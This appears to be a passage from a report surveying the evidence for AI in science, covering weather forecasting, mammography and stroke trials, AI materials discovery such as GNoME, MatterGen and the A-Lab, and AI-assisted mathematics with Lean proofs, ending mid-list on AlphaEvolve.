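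India's weather service has since adopted the idea. Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026) reported that the service launched its own AI-assisted monsoon forecast in May 2026. The forecast predicts when the monsoon will arrive in 3,196 local districts, up to four weeks ahead, with a typical error of four days.

### What physical models would have achieved

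Physics-based forecasts have gained roughly one day of lead time per decade, so a five-day forecast is about as good as a four-day forecast was ten years earlier. A DeepMind paper in *Nature* in August 2026 reported that the company's hurricane model gained about a day, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). AI has therefore advanced hurricane forecasts by about ten years of normal progress, and ECMWF's rain forecasts by five to ten years.

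If AI models stopped improving now, physical models would catch up with them at forecasting hurricanes in the mid-2030s. The AI models' one-day lead would shrink by a tenth of a day each year, so the total gain would be 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1, equivalent to one extra day of warning for five and a half years. This estimate is probably too low, because AI models are still improving, and better physical models will give AI models better starting states and training data.

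Comparisons with raw physical forecasts overstate the advantage of AI models. WeatherNext 2's temperature score was 25 percent better than the raw ensemble's, but the standard correction alone improved the ensemble's score by 14 percent. Against the corrected ensemble, WeatherNext 2's advantage falls to about 13 percent (1 − 0.75/0.86), and GenCast's falls to between 3 and 4 percent. Weather services could correct the AI forecasts too, which might restore some of their advantage.

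Several companies and public agencies built good AI forecasting models within a few years of each other, all of them narrow systems, so no single model deserves much of the credit. AI weather forecasting has firmly reached the third grade of evidence, routine use, and independent researchers have confirmed much of the gain in accuracy. Nobody has yet measured how many lives or harvests the better forecasts have saved.

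## Medical imaging

Doctors may need years to find out whether they were right to call a scan clear. The strongest evidence on AI in medical imaging comes from mammography, the X-ray screening of healthy women for breast cancer. A randomised trial in Sweden followed more than 100,000 women for two years.

### How a classifier reads a scan

An image classifier learns from scans paired with correct answers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how the German company Vara trained a classifier on more than 2 million mammogram images. Each image had a label of normal, benign or malignant, based on radiologists' reports and biopsies, and the developers used women's later screenings to confirm the normal labels. Radiologists also drew outlines on more than 200,000 images.

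Vara's models are *convolutional neural networks*, which pass small filters over every part of an image. The first filters detect simple patterns such as edges, and later ones combine these into larger patterns, such as a lump with spiky borders. The software turns the results for all of a woman's images into one score from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious).

Developers and hospitals must decide how to use the scores. Vara's developers used separate sets of past scans to choose two thresholds. About 60 percent of scans fall below the lower one, and the software tags them as normal. About 1.5 percent fall above the upper one and can trigger an alert. The software leaves the rest untagged. Hospitals can also use scores to rank scans, so that radiologists read the most suspicious first, or to replace one of two human readers on low-scoring scans.

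European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram and recall a woman for more tests if they suspect cancer. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 women, and 8 of them have a cancer that doctors will diagnose now or before the next screening. The radiologists recall 26 women, of whom 6 have cancer.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of cancers that screening finds | 6/8 = 75% |
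| Specificity | Share of women without cancer who are not recalled | 972/992 = 98% |
| Recall rate | Share of all women recalled | 26/1,000 = 2.6% |
| Interval cancers | Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one | 2 per 1,000 |

Even with two human readers, Germany's breast cancer screening programme found only about 70 percent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. A lower threshold for recall would find more cancers but cause more false alarms.

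### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or the usual two readers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A program called Transpara scored each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or less, and two read the roughly 7 percent that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more, but radiologists were told to read each scan before switching the marks on.

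*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main result, the number of interval cancers over the following two years.

| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
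| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. The increase in detection is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result for interval cancers is less certain. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news item based on the journal's announcement, reports a 12 percent reduction, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and the result was narrowly within that limit. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38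 versus 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 versus 59), which is encouraging, though these numbers are small.

The trial used one AI program and one make of scanner in one country, and its radiologists were mostly experienced.

### PRAIM

Eisemann and colleagues' PRAIM study covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites, many more than MASAI. It was not randomised, as radiologists chose for each scan whether to use Vara's software. Vara employs some of the study's authors. After statistical adjustment, the researchers estimated that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a gain of 17.6 percent, while the recall rate stayed about the same.

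Much of that gain depends on the adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI software to get quickly through scans it had tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest, which left a larger share of the cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of only about 8 percent. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to scans that had a similar chance of being read with or without AI. The correction is reasonable, and they found almost no effect when they tested it on a sham intervention, but it can't replace random assignment. PRAIM is better evidence that AI can work across many clinics and five makes of scanner than of the exact size of the benefit.

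### Why finding more cancers need not save lives

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and diagnosing one of these is called *overdiagnosis*. Doctors usually can't tell which cancers these are, so they treat every cancer they find, and some women have surgery or radiotherapy they don't need.

MASAI gives a rough idea of how many of the extra cancers were urgent. The two groups were randomly assigned and nearly the same size, so they should have had about the same number of cancers. Yet after two years doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI had found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within those two years without AI. Some would have been found at the next screening or later, perhaps when they were harder to treat, and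 others might never have caused harm. If AI mostly finds dangerous cancers early, the comparison group should gradually catch up in later rounds of screening.

Overdiagnosis also inflates sensitivity, because every harmless cancer that screening finds counts as a success. If all 65 additional cancers in the AI group were harmless, excluding them would lower the group's sensitivity to 273 out of 355, or 77 percent, and shrink its lead from about 7 percentage points to 3.

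The types of cancer found are mixed evidence on whether the extra detections were overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were *in situ*, meaning the abnormal cells had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. In situ cancers are the usual worry because many never spread, but 12 of the 23 were high-grade and none were low-grade. AI-supported screening also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade 1, the least aggressive grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, interprets the extra cancers as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That seems too confident before results from later rounds. Overdiagnosis is a greater concern in PRAIM, where in situ cancers made up more than half of the estimated gain and the increase in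 invasive cancers could have been due to chance.

Longer survival after diagnosis would not prove that earlier detection extends life either. Suppose a woman would have found a lump at 63 and died at 68. If a scan finds it at 60 and she still dies at 68, her survival after diagnosis rises from five years to eight without her living any longer.

Nobody has yet shown that adding AI to mammography saves lives, which would require comparing deaths. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* notes that randomised trials have found that mammography itself reduces deaths, so a further reduction from AI is plausible. But even the MASAI trial is probably too small to detect one. If 40 women in the comparison group eventually died of their cancers and AI prevented one death in ten, the difference would be four deaths, which chance could easily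 produce or hide.

### Strokes and lung cancer

Speed matters more in a stroke than in almost any other condition doctors diagnose with scans. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, specialists can sometimes pull it out with a device threaded through the blood vessels, a procedure called *thrombectomy*. AI software can help local doctors spot suitable patients and send them to a specialist centre.

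NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that the thrombectomy rate doubled from 2.3 to 4.6 percent of patients at 26 hospitals that introduced AI stroke software. But the rate also rose from 1.6 to 2.6 percent at hospitals without it, according to The Independent. With the same one-point increase, the rate at the 26 hospitals would have reached 3.3 percent; with the same proportional increase, it would have reached about 3.7 percent. The remaining increase of roughly 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points may reflect the software and any other differences between the two groups of hospitals.

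The study also linked AI to a 64-minute cut in the time patients spent at a local hospital before transfer, and to better recovery by the time they went home. Doctors may have used the software most on patients who already looked like good candidates for treatment, so the link with recovery is weaker evidence than a trial would be. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, a Swedish before-and-after comparison, reported that the median time from brain scan to the start of thrombectomy fell from 47 to 35 minutes.

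A large trial found no evidence that using AI to prioritise chest X-rays speeds up lung cancer diagnosis. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, LungIMPACT, in which AI software assessed chest X-rays at five English hospital groups. On randomly chosen days, the software also moved the X-rays it judged abnormal to the front of the queue. The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays. Prioritisation cut the median wait for a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34, but patients still waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan, the same as on other days. The time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

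Patients usually waited weeks for a CT scan, so the X-ray report was not the main source of delay. In an earlier, smaller study, some of the same researchers had radiographers read each X-ray immediately and send suspicious cases for a CT scan that day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32 without AI.

LungIMPACT tested only the order in which X-rays were read, not whether AI can catch cancers that people miss. Of 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the radiologist reported as normal and the software marked as abnormal. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both marked the X-ray as abnormal. Acting on the software's warnings might have helped them, but it would also have meant responding to many false alarms. Experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the software and the radiologist disagreed and found nothing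 to act on in 21,511.

### How radiologists respond to AI

In the two mammography studies, radiologists often overruled the software. PRAIM's radiologists saw 2,233 alerts on scans they had judged clear and changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers among scans that the software had tagged as normal. In MASAI, radiologists were told to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39 percent of these women.

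In both studies, radiologists were asked to form their own view before seeing the software's marks, which probably limited *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

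Doctors could also lose skill if they come to rely on AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, ranks colonoscopy alongside breast screening as having the strongest evidence of benefit from AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. Doctors found at least one growth in 28 percent of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22 percent of those they did without AI afterwards. The patients were different and the study was not randomised, so loss of skill isn't the only possible explanation. Nobody appears to have measured this effect over several years in mammography. A programme that halves the number of readings would also give trainees less practice, which matters if inexperienced readers are the most easily misled.

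### Authorised devices

US regulators have authorised far more AI devices than researchers have tested this thoroughly. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list up to June 2026, of which 1,230 were in radiology. The list includes new versions of old products, and merging them leaves about 1,195 devices. About 96 percent of the authorisations used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

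The number of authorised devices is a poor measure of medical progress, because few companies report evidence that patients did better. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices and found that six reported data from randomised trials and three reported patient outcomes. This count can miss trials published after a device goes on sale. Many of the devices do modest jobs, such as sharpening scanner images, and may not need a trial of patient outcomes.

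### Narrow classifiers and general models

The systems in these trials are narrow, but general models can read images too. A doctor can upload almost any kind of scan and ask what is wrong. On Radiology's Last Exam, a set of 50 difficult cases published in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis in 30 percent and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released a few months later, in 51 percent. Trainee radiologists scored 45 percent and qualified ones 83 percent. Newer models may well have come closer to the qualified radiologists' score.

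General models adapted for medicine have also improved. Google released one such model, the small and open MedGemma 1.5, in January 2026. In Google's own tests, it classified 61 percent of disease findings correctly on CT scans and 65 percent on MRI scans, up from 58 and 51 percent for the previous version.

These scores can't be compared directly with MASAI's. Difficult cases test broad knowledge, while screening requires making the same judgement thousands of times with very few false alarms. In the example of 1,000 women, a specificity of 98 percent means 20 false alarms, but 95 percent would mean about 50. Developers of a narrow classifier can set its threshold to keep false alarms at a chosen level, which is harder with a model that answers in sentences. No general model appears to have gone through a screening trial on MASAI's scale. In autumn 2026, the FDA was still asking for advice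 on how to evaluate devices built on generative AI, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*.

General models are most likely to help with rare diseases, where there are too few labelled scans to train a classifier, and with questions that draw on a patient's whole history. A pause in frontier training would hold back progress in both areas, but it would not stop developers from improving narrow classifiers. For example, Vara updated its models three times during the PRAIM study.

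Further improvement may also be difficult for other reasons. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one mammography model on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1 percent, but it did not give that score to more of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Several rival models had almost the same overall accuracy, which led the researchers to suspect a ceiling on accuracy.

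### A second reader, or a longer wait

MASAI compared AI with its most obvious substitute, a second human reader. AI saved 48,444 readings and detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, though the value of these extra detections is uncertain. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans that the software had tagged as normal. At that speed, MASAI's saving would be about 525 hours of radiologists' time for 53,000 women, or roughly a third of one person's working year. The true figure could be higher, since reading without AI may take longer. It is unclear whether this is worth the price of the software, and the researchers are still studying the economics.

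*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries find double reading hard to sustain because they lack experienced breast radiologists. The realistic alternatives to AI there are a single reader or a longer wait, so AI could add considerably more than it did in Sweden. It could also save more time if programmes let it clear some scans alone. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the 57 percent of scans tagged as normal, AI-supported screening would still have found 16.7 percent more cancers than ordinary double reading. The study did not test this approach, which would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among those scans.

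A different kind of scan may catch more interval cancers than better reading of mammograms would. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 37. MRI can reveal tumours that mammograms don't show, and in a Dutch trial of women with very dense breast tissue, offering it halved the number of interval cancers. MRI is too expensive to offer everyone, but AI may help choose who should have it.

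All the advances that these trials and hospital studies support came from narrow systems. Mammography and stroke software have reached the third grade of evidence, routine use. MASAI comes close to the fourth because it is a randomised trial that measured cancers and workload, but it has not yet shown that women live longer or need less treatment.

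## Materials discovery

Batteries, computer chips and jet engines depend on solid materials with particular properties, which chemists have traditionally found by slow trial and error. Many of these solids are crystals, in which the atoms form a repeating pattern. AI researchers have mainly tried to predict which new crystals could exist. They have produced very long lists of candidates, but laboratories have made only a small fraction of these crystals, and chemists dispute how many of the ones made are new.

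### What "stable" means

A crystal is stable if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other crystals. Suppose chemists know two compounds of elements A and B. One is three-quarters A and has an energy of −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom, relative to the pure elements. The other is three-quarters B and has an energy of −0.60 eV. An equal mixture of the two contains as much A as B and averages −0.50 eV. A proposed crystal AB is therefore stable at −0.52 eV, but at −0.47 eV it would tend to break down into the other two. The lowest energies available at each composition form the *convex hull*, so at −0.47 eV, AB is 0.03 eV, or 30 millielectronvolts (meV), above the hull.

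These calculations usually assume a temperature of absolute zero, and they don't show whether anyone can make the crystal. Diamond is slightly above the hull, because graphite has a lower energy, yet it lasts indefinitely. A stable crystal may never form if its ingredients settle into something else first.

Researchers calculate the energies using *density functional theory* (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. Computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms makes a calculation take about eight times as long. A neural network trained on past DFT results can estimate the energy far faster, and researchers then run DFT only on promising candidates. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) test models in this role in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* and point out that a model can predict energy well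 and still misjudge stability. For example, a small error of 40 meV would make the unstable version of AB look stable.

### GNoME

Google DeepMind's GNoME predicts the total energy of a crystal, which it represents as a network of atoms linked to their neighbours. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) first trained it on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database, then ran six rounds of the same four steps.

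1. *Propose.* Software altered known crystals, for example by replacing some atoms of one element with another. This produced more than a billion candidates over the whole project. A separate branch started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements of the atoms for each.
2. *Filter.* GNoME estimated each candidate's energy, and the team dropped those that looked unstable.
3. *Calculate.* The team ran DFT on the rest.
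4. *Retrain.* The results became training data for the next round.

In the first round, fewer than 6 percent of the altered crystals that passed the filter were stable according to DFT. By the last round, more than 80 percent were. In earlier searches the rate was about 1 percent, so finding one stable crystal took about 100 calculations, compared with little more than one in the last round.

GNoME found 2.2 million crystal structures that were stable compared with the materials in earlier databases. Many of these were unstable compared with other new structures, which left 381,000 new stable crystals, compared with about 48,000 known before.

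Other scientists had independently made 736 of the crystals GNoME predicted. This is good evidence that its predictions can be right, but those crystals would have been made without GNoME.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, called GNoME an exciting advance but found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Their criticism about usefulness seems especially strong, because GNoME selects for stability, and most stable crystals have no obvious use. On novelty, Merchant and colleagues reported more than 45,500 structural patterns that were not in the Materials Project, so the list is not just known crystals with one element swapped. They also identified 528 possible lithium conductors for batteries, though only by calculation.

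Chemists would still have had plenty of candidate materials without GNoME. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues report in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) that three public databases now each list around 100,000 compounds as stable.

### MatterGen

Microsoft's MatterGen, a diffusion model like AlphaFold 3, starts from the property a chemist wants and turns random arrangements of atoms into plausible crystals. According to *MatterGen* (2023), the developers first trained it on stable crystals in general, then added small networks that steer it toward a requested property. They used these networks to propose magnets made from elements with a low risk of supply problems.

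In the main laboratory test, Microsoft asked MatterGen for a material with a *bulk modulus*, or resistance to squeezing, of 200 gigapascals. MatterGen proposed TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. A partner laboratory in Shenzhen made it and measured 169 gigapascals, about 15 percent below the target. But the tantalum and chromium atoms were mixed at random instead of occupying the separate positions MatterGen had predicted. Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that chemists had already made this disordered form in 1971, and *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) argues that MatterGen had been trained on it. The test is therefore modest evidence that MatterGen can propose materials with a requested property, but not evidence that it can discover new ones.

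### Disorder and the A-Lab

The same problem affects many AI predictions. A standard DFT calculation needs every atom to have a definite place, so the databases describe perfectly ordered crystals. In real crystals, two elements often share the same positions at random, especially if the material formed at high temperature. About half of the entries in the main database of experimental structures have some disorder of this kind. A chemist who tries to make a "new" ordered crystal from a list of predictions may therefore produce a disordered material that others described decades ago.

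It can also be hard to tell which form a laboratory has made. Chemists compare the sample's X-ray pattern with the pattern each structure would produce. Ordering adds extra lines to the pattern, but iron and cobalt scatter X-rays so similarly that the lines from their ordering would be at most 0.04 percent as intense as the strongest line.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, became the best-known case. Language models trained on published syntheses proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other models analyzed the X-ray patterns. If a recipe failed, an algorithm used the observed reactions to choose different ingredients. In 2023 the team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days.

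Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new, in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). They judged two-thirds to be known disordered versions of the predicted crystals. In an *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and four whose X-ray patterns were inconclusive, which left 36 successes out of 57. They also explained that by "new" they had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They still count a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

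The correction largely concedes the critics' point about novelty, but the A-Lab's ability to make compounds without human help has held up better. The corrected text of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 30 percent of the 353 recipes worked, but the algorithm found working recipes for six targets that the language models' recipes had not produced at all. Slow reactions caused 11 of the 17 failures. People later made two of the missing compounds by regrinding the powders and heating them to higher temperatures, which the A-Lab could not do by itself.

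### How often predicted crystals form

Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to make 34 compounds from the public databases by melting the elements together. They also compared their results with earlier tests.

| Test | Tried | Formed | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A-Lab | 57 | 36 | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
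| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

The tests used different standards, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Two of Di Gianluca and colleagues' eight compounds formed a different crystal structure from the predicted one. Earlier chemists had recorded the composition of one of those two, but not its structure.

The most successful team, Gautier's, worked in the 2010s without these AI systems. They searched one family of compounds that chemists understood well, carefully calculated the energies of competing crystals, and chose targets with a large margin of stability. Chemical knowledge and ordinary DFT can therefore do very well on a small, familiar problem. AI's advantage is in searching everywhere else, where predictions are much less reliable. Of the 31 Florida targets in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable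 in another.

The Florida team also found a rule for choosing better targets. Eleven of the 34 were below the hull in one of the databases, had less than a 20 percent predicted chance of disorder, and had structures whose atoms would spring back if nudged. Eight of these 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team found the rule after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new compounds.

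### Simulating materials

The Florida team used MatterSim, a *machine-learned force field*, to check whether the atoms would spring back. Such force fields may matter more than the lists of crystals, because scientists can use them to study materials that already exist.

MACE, another family of force fields, takes the positions and elements of a set of atoms and returns their energy. It calculates this energy by adding up a contribution from each atom, based on that atom's neighbours within a certain distance. The force on each atom follows from how the energy changes when that atom moves. A program uses the forces to move all the atoms a tiny step forward in time, then repeats the calculation, perhaps millions of times. A battery researcher, for example, can use such a simulation to watch lithium ions move through a solid.

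Simulating the motion of atoms with density functional theory (DFT) is so slow that routine simulations cover only a few hundred atoms for a few hundred trillionths of a second. According to *MACE-OFF* (2023), the computing time for MACE, a machine-learning model, rises in proportion to the number of atoms. Simulating ten times as many atoms therefore takes ten times as long with MACE, compared with about a thousand times as long with DFT.

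Scientists used to train a separate force field for each material, which required new, computationally intensive calculations. MACE-MP-0 is a single force field that covers 89 elements, and researchers can use it without further training. *Machine learning interatomic potentials and orientational defects in polymers* (2026) used a related model for organic molecules to study a plant-based resin that hardens under light. *Low-Dimensional Materials* describes a larger project in which researchers combined force fields with a classifier to screen more than 150,000 known and predicted structures. They found 887 that might peel into sheets a few atoms thick and were missing from the standard databases of such materials.

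*A Study on the Fine-Tuning Performance of Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials (U-MLIPs)* (2025) warns that a simulation can run smoothly and still give inaccurate values for a material's properties. MACE also leaves out direct forces between distant atoms. Researchers can reduce some of these errors by fine-tuning the model on a few DFT calculations for the material they are studying.

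### The Toner-Rodgers paper

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper that seemed to show how much AI helps materials scientists in practice. He claimed that a US company with more than 1,000 researchers had introduced an AI tool to its teams at random. According to The Decoder, the teams with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product innovations. Random assignment would have made this unusually strong evidence, and journalists and economists cited the paper widely.

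After a confidential review, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025) that it had no confidence in the paper's data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It did not publish the details of its findings, citing privacy law. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, MIT economists who were thanked in the paper, said nobody should rely on its results.

Toner-Rodgers's paper is not reliable evidence for or against AI, but its numbers still circulate. In January 2026, Rock-Torcivia's *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* cited a market research firm's claim that researchers using AI make 44 percent more materials discoveries. Toner-Rodgers reported the same figure, and his paper is very probably the source.

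### Self-driving laboratories in 2026

A *self-driving laboratory* uses each experiment's result to choose the next one, much as GNoME used each round of calculations. Chip.pl's *Naukowcy mają sześć nowych stopów do druku 3D* (July 2026) reported that Yu Zou's team had used one to find six promising alloys of nickel, cobalt and chromium within a few weeks. One was about 4.5 percent better at keeping its hardness when hot than Inconel 625, a common industrial alloy. The improvement is small, but the new alloy is also simpler, with only three elements.

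Radical AI, a New York company, says its laboratory can make and test more than 25 alloys a day. Its software also reads papers and forms hypotheses, which brings it close to an agent. The number of alloys is little evidence that any of them is useful. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago kept people in charge of strategy and used software to monitor the experiments and alert them when progress slows. UChicago's *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs* reports that the team made a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons 150 percent better than polymers made with the previous leading technique.

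General language models can also propose materials, but so far the results are mostly calculations. WashU's *Some assembly required, with machine learning* (2026) describes language-model agents that designed ten porous materials for collecting water from air. In simulations, all ten outperformed the best aluminium-based materials. For its *Material Discovery Bench*, the start-up Discovered Materials asked seven general models to find heat-conducting insulators for chips. Based on DFT calculations, each model found an average of between 1.3 and 4 new materials per run, but only one material across all the models had a plausible recipe. General models may be more useful as assistants for now. The Florida team had Anthropic's Claude write analysis code, fit X-ray patterns and search the literature, while people checked the work and made the final decisions.

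### From a crystal to a product

Even if one of GNoME's 528 possible lithium conductors would make an excellent solid battery electrolyte, a company would still have to do more work before selling it.

1. Find a recipe, with the right ingredients, temperatures and heating times.
2. Confirm that the sample has the intended structure and measure how well it conducts.
3. Form it into thin layers, where cracks, impurities and the boundaries between grains may block the ions.
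4. Build batteries and charge them hundreds of times to see whether the electrolyte reacts with the other parts.
5. Produce it by the tonne at a competitive price, and persuade battery makers to change their factories.

GNoME helps only before the first step. Self-driving laboratories can speed up the first two steps and sometimes the third, but the last two steps depend on long tests and large investments. The published evidence for GNoME's crystals, MatterGen's oxide and Zou's alloys comes from calculations and laboratory samples, so it doesn't show that any is in commercial use.

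GNoME is a narrow system, while MatterGen and the general-purpose MACE models are scientific foundation models. Researchers routinely use force fields such as MACE, which meets the third grade of evidence. A few hundred of GNoME's predictions have been independently confirmed, which is the second grade, but the great majority have only a test score. MatterGen and the self-driving laboratories have produced real samples, but mostly their own developers or partners measured them.

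## General language models in mathematics and theoretical physics

Mathematicians can check a proposed proof at a desk, whereas chemists have to make a proposed crystal to know whether it can exist. If someone writes the proof in a suitable form, a computer can check it. Easy checking makes mathematics well suited to general language models, which produce many wrong answers along with the right ones. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and each check takes almost no effort, a user can run a thousand attempts and keep the ten or so that work.

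Progress in 2026 was very fast. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented a model's attempts at ten research problems and warned that they were hard to verify without expert review. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

### From a problem to a checked proof

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and every step of its proof. A small core program, the *kernel*, checks the proof and rejects it if any step does not follow by fixed rules from definitions, theorems already proved and a few standard axioms. Many of those theorems come from Mathlib, a free library.

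Researchers typically use a *reasoning model*, a language model trained to work through many intermediate steps before it answers.

1. A person states the problem, sometimes in several versions, because nobody knows whether the answer is yes or no.
2. The model, or a group of agents, writes arguments, tests ideas by running code, and revises what fails.
3. Experts read the surviving argument, or a model translates it into Lean.
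4. If Lean rejects a step, the model repairs it and tries again.
5. People confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

OpenAI used this method on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. The problem is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

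*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, all running on an unreleased model. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without friction in about 50 hours, and OpenAI passed their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had found a vortex that narrows and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's released flagship model, then helped formalize the proof in Lean in another 17 hours.

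In this solution, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official wording of the problem allows this, but the solution doesn't show whether a fluid can do the same without an outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) adds that the result has no immediate practical consequences, because the equations treat fluids as perfectly smooth, while real fluids consist of molecules.

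### What a Lean proof leaves open

A valid Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but it is weak evidence that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Astra returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

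Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one step, the paper limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the Lean code needs five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem therefore looks secure, but mathematicians who want to learn from the paper still have to check it themselves.

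### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better algorithms and mathematical objects rather than for proofs.

1. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic checker that scores whatever the program produces.
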